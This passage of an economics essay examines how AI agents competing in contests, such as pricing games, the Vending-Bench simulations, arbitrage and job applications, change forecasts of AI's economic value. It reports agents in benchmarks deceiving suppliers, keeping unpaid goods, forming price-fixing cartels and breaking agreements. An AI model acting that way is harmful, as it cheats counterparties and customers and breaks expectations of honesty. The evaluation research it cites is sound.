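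When the researchers gave the two largest of the five firms this best-response software, prices fell almost to the equilibrium. But the software used the market's exact equations, which a real firm wouldn't know. The assumption of fixed spending also makes collusion unusually attractive, because producing less never reduces the firms' total revenue. The tests ran from August 2024 to March 2025, so they show little about how current models would behave.

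### Vending machines run by rival models

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has newer results. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts one agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. The agent starts with $500. Epoch AI, a research group, describes its tasks as ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

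In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models six times each on their own and four times together in Arena games. The balances come from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
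| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Andon Labs found no collusion between these models, yet together they kept 78% of what they had made alone. Competing sellers can evidently make a large profit without agreeing on prices, at least when only three of them can serve a location. The agents may also have sold different products, or their customers may not have switched machines to save a few cents.

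The balances overstate what the agents contributed, because all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for, which raised its owner's balance by the amount the supplier lost.

Earlier models formed price agreements. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last despite these agreements.

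One reason may be that agents often broke their agreements. In July 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was buying drinks for $1.50 and proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When its rivals agreed, it charged $2.14, which gave it a chance to take their customers.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in that round, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that after Opus 5 abandoned one agreement, it waited a week to tell Kimi K3, which faced low prices from both competitors in the meantime.

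These results don't show how much the agreements raised anyone's income. Andon Labs could measure this by running the same models with and without email. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Would the high prices last?

The experiments had between two and five main competitors, and no new seller could join. New sellers could remove the owners' profits even if the price stayed high. If the two kiosks kept charging $3, newcomers could open more kiosks at the same price until each one barely covered its running costs. The profit would then have been spent on kiosks that nobody needed. A newcomer might also undercut the others and end the high price.

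Simulated customers are another weakness. In Bichler and colleagues' market, the same number of people buy at €7.20 as at €2, but real customers could buy less or go elsewhere. Agents may also behave differently when they know nobody will be harmed. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Real owners would also face competition law. A cartel organized by email leaves evidence, and a company could forbid its agent from discussing prices with competitors. Such a ban would not prevent the high prices in the other two sets of experiments, because those agents never exchanged messages. Small changes in what the agents saw had large effects, so testing a model in one set-up does not reliably predict how it would price in another.

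Collusion would be much harder for arbitrage bots. Suppose two bots agree to take turns and bid only $1 for each $100 price gap. A third bot that detects the gap can bid $2 and capture all of it. This bot needs no shop or regular customers, whereas a new vending machine owner would need a machine, stock and permission to use the location. If the third bot uses a new address, the other two may not know which bot to retaliate against.

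Entry into arbitrage isn't always easy, though, and just two searchers dominate arbitrage with centralized exchanges, so they might collude. But the only direct evidence of how leading bots react to each other suggests that they compete. The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway paid builders much more once it had a serious competitor.

### Testing this on real prices

Deshpande and Jacobson cite research by Assad, Clark and colleagues on German petrol stations as real-world evidence of algorithmic collusion, but those stations used older pricing software. Data on language-model agents may soon exist. Bichler and colleagues mention a blueprint that Anthropic released in September 2026 for shop agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

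A good study would record each shop's prices, sales and wholesale costs before and after it adopted an agent, and compare towns where one shop, several shops or all of them had done so. Shops with no local rival would be a useful comparison because they have nobody to collude with. Their margins over wholesale cost might rise by 5%, while margins rose by 20% where all the competing shops had adopted agents. Better pricing could then explain the first 5%, and weaker competition would probably explain the rest. If agents cut the shops' running costs and prices fell by a similar amount, customers would get the gain.

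The shops would also need to report what information their agents had access to and whether the agents exchanged messages. Researchers would have to track prices for several years, since high margins might last only until new sellers arrived.

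## How far forecasts of AI's economic value should be adjusted

Few people earn a living from arbitrage bots or vending machines, so adjusting a forecast for the whole economy requires knowing how much ordinary paid work turns into a contest when everyone gets a better agent, and how much those contests cost. Some of the best evidence from outside finance comes from job applications.

### Applying for jobs with AI

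A job usually goes to one applicant, so a better application wins work mainly by taking it from somebody else. A better application can still create some value if it helps the employer see who would do the job well.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. The table compares jobs posted before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023, the site introduced its own one-click tool for writing proposals.

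| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that an employer hires someone, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |

Applicants spent about a quarter less time on each application, but employers received more than twice as many. Multiplying the averages suggests that applicants together spent about 68 minutes applying for each job, up from 43. These figures are rough because many applications lack usable time data and the later average covers only jobs posted from late March 2024.

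In Tullock's contest, lowering the cost of effort leaves total spending unchanged if the number of contenders stays the same. Here, 46% more people applied over a slightly shorter period, while the number of suitable jobs posted each month hardly changed. ChatGPT may not be the only reason for the extra applications, since other events could also have brought more programmers to the site.

Employers also learned less from proposals. Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was a sign that the applicant had read the job post and would probably do the work well. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, giving the most weight to tailoring, and compared some of its scores with people's. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26. After ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal,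 and a good one no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job.

To estimate the effect of losing this information, the researchers modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals. Employers in the model had to choose by price, ratings and other visible details. They hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, and employers could no longer tell what the extra money would buy.

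In this model, wages fell by 5%, and workers' total benefit from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent any time writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages roughly made up for worse hires. The total value to both sides fell by 1%, whereas a forecast based only on the time saved on writing would have shown a gain.

The simulation probably overstates the loss of information, since employers can still learn something from some proposals. It also leaves out other effects of language models, such as helping the hired worker write the code. An employer filling a permanent position can interview people, so the written application matters less than it does for a $100 job.

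An individual applicant can still benefit from the tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used the tool's introduction on the same website to compare workers with and without access, and found that access made an employer more likely to contact an applicant. But this is an advantage over people without the tool, so it would disappear if everyone had it. Anthropic employees whose agents ran on Opus had a similar advantage over people whose agents ran on Haiku.

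Even the lead may not exist everywhere. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without bringing more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can hide or reveal differences in skill, depending on the conditions. If the best workers also get the most out of AI, for example, employers may recognize them more easily.

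### When agents search and bargain

People do many things, such as applying for jobs, less often because they take time. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, considers what happens when agents reduce the time and effort needed to search, apply and negotiate. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using a market, such as finding prices and writing contracts, largely explain how firms are organized. The chapter draws on existing evidence and theory and offers no new measurements.

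Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cause congestion. An applicant who sends 100 tailored letters instead of five has a better chance of getting a job, but each letter takes up an employer's time and makes the other letters harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues said in their 2025 draft that many firms were already receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years.

Bargaining could change in a similar way. People usually settle quickly because they have other things to do, but an agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and continue for months. The chapter's example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

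The best human negotiators can charge high fees because there are few of them. A developer can copy an AI agent for almost nothing, so Shahidi and colleagues expect its fees to be lower. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend more when more is at stake.

Suppose a landlord would accept $1,500 a month for an apartment and a tenant would pay up to $1,600. Over a year, they have $1,200 to divide. If each side's share of that money equals its share of what the two spend on computing for their agents, as in Tullock's contest, each spends $300. They still split the $1,200 equally, so each keeps $300 after that expense. If they had agreed on $1,550 in ten minutes without agents, each would have kept $600.

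Real negotiations probably depend less on computing than this, and agents can also create value by finding tenants apartments that suit them better. They could help people avoid bad deals too. Many phone customers choose a contract that doesn't fit their usage, and the phone company profits from the mistake. An agent could choose the right contract, although much of the customer's gain would be the company's loss.

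Companies may respond to easier searching by making their prices harder to compare. Online shopping mostly didn't eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists expected it to. So forecasters shouldn't assume that customers will get the whole gain.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest charging for actions that have become too cheap, such as a fee for each social media post. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge AI systems for each visit. These charges work like the minimum fee on Base.

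### How much work is a contest?

There is no sound estimate of the share of paid work that is mainly a contest. Adding up the costs of the obvious candidates, such as trading, advertising, litigation and lobbying, would give the wrong answer.

An estimate of how much work is competitive would be too high if it counted all legal work and advertising. Legal services in national statistics include both writing contracts that let companies work together and helping one company sue another. Advertising for a famous soft drink may mostly take customers from another famous soft drink, but an advertisement for a new dentist tells people something useful.

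Identifying competitive work by job title would also miss much of it, because titles don't show whether people spend their time competing. An engineer who makes a trading firm's software a millionth of a second faster counts as a software worker, and a hospital manager who spends a week preparing a grant bid counts as a manager.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made a related estimate for new tasks in which AI manipulates people, based on studies of social media. Such tasks could raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 2% while lowering people's welfare by 0.72%, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI to do as much harm as social media, and that he ignores the benefits of useful new tasks. His main forecast leaves out both kinds of new task. Manipulation is also different from rivalry, because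 two honest lawyers can still use up most of what their clients are fighting over.

Researchers could estimate the contest share better by rating individual tasks instead of occupations. For each task that the US government's O*NET database lists under a job, raters could judge how much better off customers or the public would be if every competing firm did twice as much of it. If all accounting firms prepared twice as many sets of accounts, more companies would have accounts, but extra sales calls from every firm would mostly cancel each other out. Weighting the ratings by wages would give a rough contest share, though raters would often disagree about tasks such as advertising.

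### What task-based forecasts count

Most task-based forecasts use some version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's share of the economy. In Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the gain is the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 1%.

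Using his own figures, Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and equipment, by about 0.7% over ten years. Anthropic used a similar method in November 2025 and got a much larger number. It sampled 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

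Anthropic then weighted the savings by how much time each occupation spends on a task and by the occupation's share of US wages. It assumed no savings on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. If the whole economy adopted the models of the time over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. The result would be about the same if AI cut the time by 80% on 11% of paid work and saved no time on the rest.

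The weakest part of this estimate is the time saved. Claude estimated it from the conversation alone, without any record of the work people did afterwards to check or correct the result. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, and its estimates were slightly less accurate than the developers' own. That test covered only software, and only how long people take without AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved its productivity estimate after allowing for failed tasks.

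Neither forecast needs to predict how far prices will fall, because a cost saving raises national productivity by the same amount whether firms keep it or pass it on to customers. Neither forecast therefore estimates what the firms using AI will earn.

The forecasts handle entry less well because they keep each task's share of the economy fixed. Cheaper accounting would attract new customers, so the true gain would be larger than forecast. But when job applications take less effort, more people apply for the same jobs, which could make the true gain smaller than forecast or even negative.

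Rivalry causes a bigger error. Suppose two companies each spend $100,000 on lawyers in a dispute over $400,000, and AI halves the cost of legal work. A task-based forecast would include a saving of $100,000. In Tullock's contest model, both companies would buy twice as much legal work and still spend $200,000 between them, so they would save nothing. The judge might make a better decision after reading twice as many documents, or might only take longer to decide.

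Anthropic found that software, management, marketing and customer service tasks contributed most to its total. Marketing is the most likely of these to involve a lot of rivalry. If wages are equal, Anthropic's method gives an hour saved on a campaign that only takes customers from a competitor the same value as an hour saved on repairing software.

Rivalry is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's forecast is so much higher than Acemoglu's. Anthropic's original estimate implies that total factor productivity would rise by about 11% in ten years, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Half of that would still be about eight times his figure. If a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from contests and was worth nothing, the estimate would fall only from 1.8% a year to 1.44%. The forecasts differ mostly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

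### Adjusting a $100 billion forecast

Suppose an eval implies that a new agent is worth $100 billion a year, and that the forecaster has correctly estimated the success rate, the value of each task and the number of tasks. Of this, $80 billion comes from production, such as repairing software and preparing accounts. The other $20 billion comes from contests over wealth that already exists. The following rates are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works:

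- **Production:** Computing and checking use up 10% of the value. Competition passes 80% to customers through lower prices, and the agents' users keep 10%. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% at first.
- **Contests:** Users keep 25%, which is less than the 39% in the estimate for Ethereum's searchers because that figure is probably too high. They pay another 25% to others, such as validators or exchanges, and use up the remaining 50% on computing, equipment and labor.

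The money that users win in contests comes from other people, so the calculation of social value has to subtract it. The table shows the result in billions of dollars.

| | Production | Contests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value implied by the eval | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Used up in resources | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Passed to customers or others | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Kept by users | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Lost by the previous owners | 0 | 20 | 20 |
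| Social value | 72 | −10 | 62 |

Users gain $13 billion, and everyone together gains $62 billion. This total, the social value, is what users keep plus what they pass on to others, minus what the previous owners lose. The contests reduce social value by the amount of resources used up, because everything else only moves from one person to another.

If s is the share of the $100 billion that comes from contests, the same rates give, in billions of dollars,

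users' gain = 10 + 15s

social value = 90 − 140s

| Contest share | Users' gain | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.75 billion | $83 billion |
| 20% | $13 billion | $62 billion |
| 50% | $17.5 billion | $20 billion |

Social value falls quickly as the contest share rises, and would reach zero at about 64%. When the share rises from 5% to 20%, social value falls by $21 billion. Of this, $7.5 billion comes from the extra resources that contests use up. The other $13.5 billion is lost because less of the original $100 billion is new value. The forecast would therefore need a large adjustment even if contests wasted nothing.

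The users' gain rises with the contest share because users in the example keep more from a contest than from production. This could be realistic if only a few firms can compete for the prizes and many can sell the service. If competition in contests were stronger and users kept only 5%, their gain would fall as the contest share rose.

For the users, the share of production value they keep matters more. If they kept 40% instead of 10%, their total gain would rise from $13 billion to $37 billion. Their customers would get $24 billion less, and social value would stay at $62 billion. Someone valuing a company that uses agents should therefore worry most about whether rivals can copy it, while someone forecasting living standards should put more effort into estimating the contest share.

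The result also depends on who loses the contests. The example assumes that the $20 billion comes from people who don't use agents, such as ordinary investors who trade at outdated prices. If it came from other users, as when two companies with agents sue each other, users as a group would lose $15 billion in the contests. Even with their $8 billion from production, they would be $7 billion worse off.

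The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as those to new customers and from more accurate share prices. A forecaster should also count only the additional resources that agents cause people to use, since companies were hiring lawyers, and traders were building fast networks, long before language models existed.

A forecaster without a sound estimate of the contest share can still publish a range. On these assumptions, a forecaster who put the share between 5% and 20% would reduce a $100 billion estimate of social value to between $62 billion and $83 billion. About $10 billion of the reduction would be the ordinary cost of running the agents and checking their work. The total adjustment is substantial but much smaller than the disagreement between Acemoglu and Anthropic.

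### High revenue and ordinary productivity growth

So far, AI companies have earned more than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an especially good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.

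*AI 2027*, a scenario known for its rapid pace, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

US productivity has grown at an ordinary rate. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and Anthropic gives 2.1% as the average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth, but that is a single quarter's increase converted to an annual rate. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the yearly one is a better guide.

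AI companies could double their revenue, and their customers could benefit, without much visible effect on national productivity. Revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of annual US output, and some of it comes from other countries. The difference between the revenue and productivity figures therefore isn't enough to conclude that competition is erasing customers' gains.

Slow adoption is another explanation for the lack of a visible productivity gain. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. If it shortened those tasks by a fifth, it would save about 1.1% of working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a gain that small, even if competition erased none of it.

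Revenue is also a poor measure of what customers gain. When a company pays $1,000 for an agent that repairs its software, it probably expects the repairs to be worth at least $1,000. But in a contest, a company may pay just to avoid falling behind. The two owners who bid against each other for a $100 prize would both pay for better agents, even though the agents would leave them both poorer, and the developer would count their payments as revenue.

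Freelancer.com can profit from applicants in the same way. By October 2025, members paying at least $10 a month could use its AI tool to write proposals. A freelancer who cancels may lose work to those who keep paying, so the fee can be worthwhile for each freelancer even if the tool brings no more jobs to the site.
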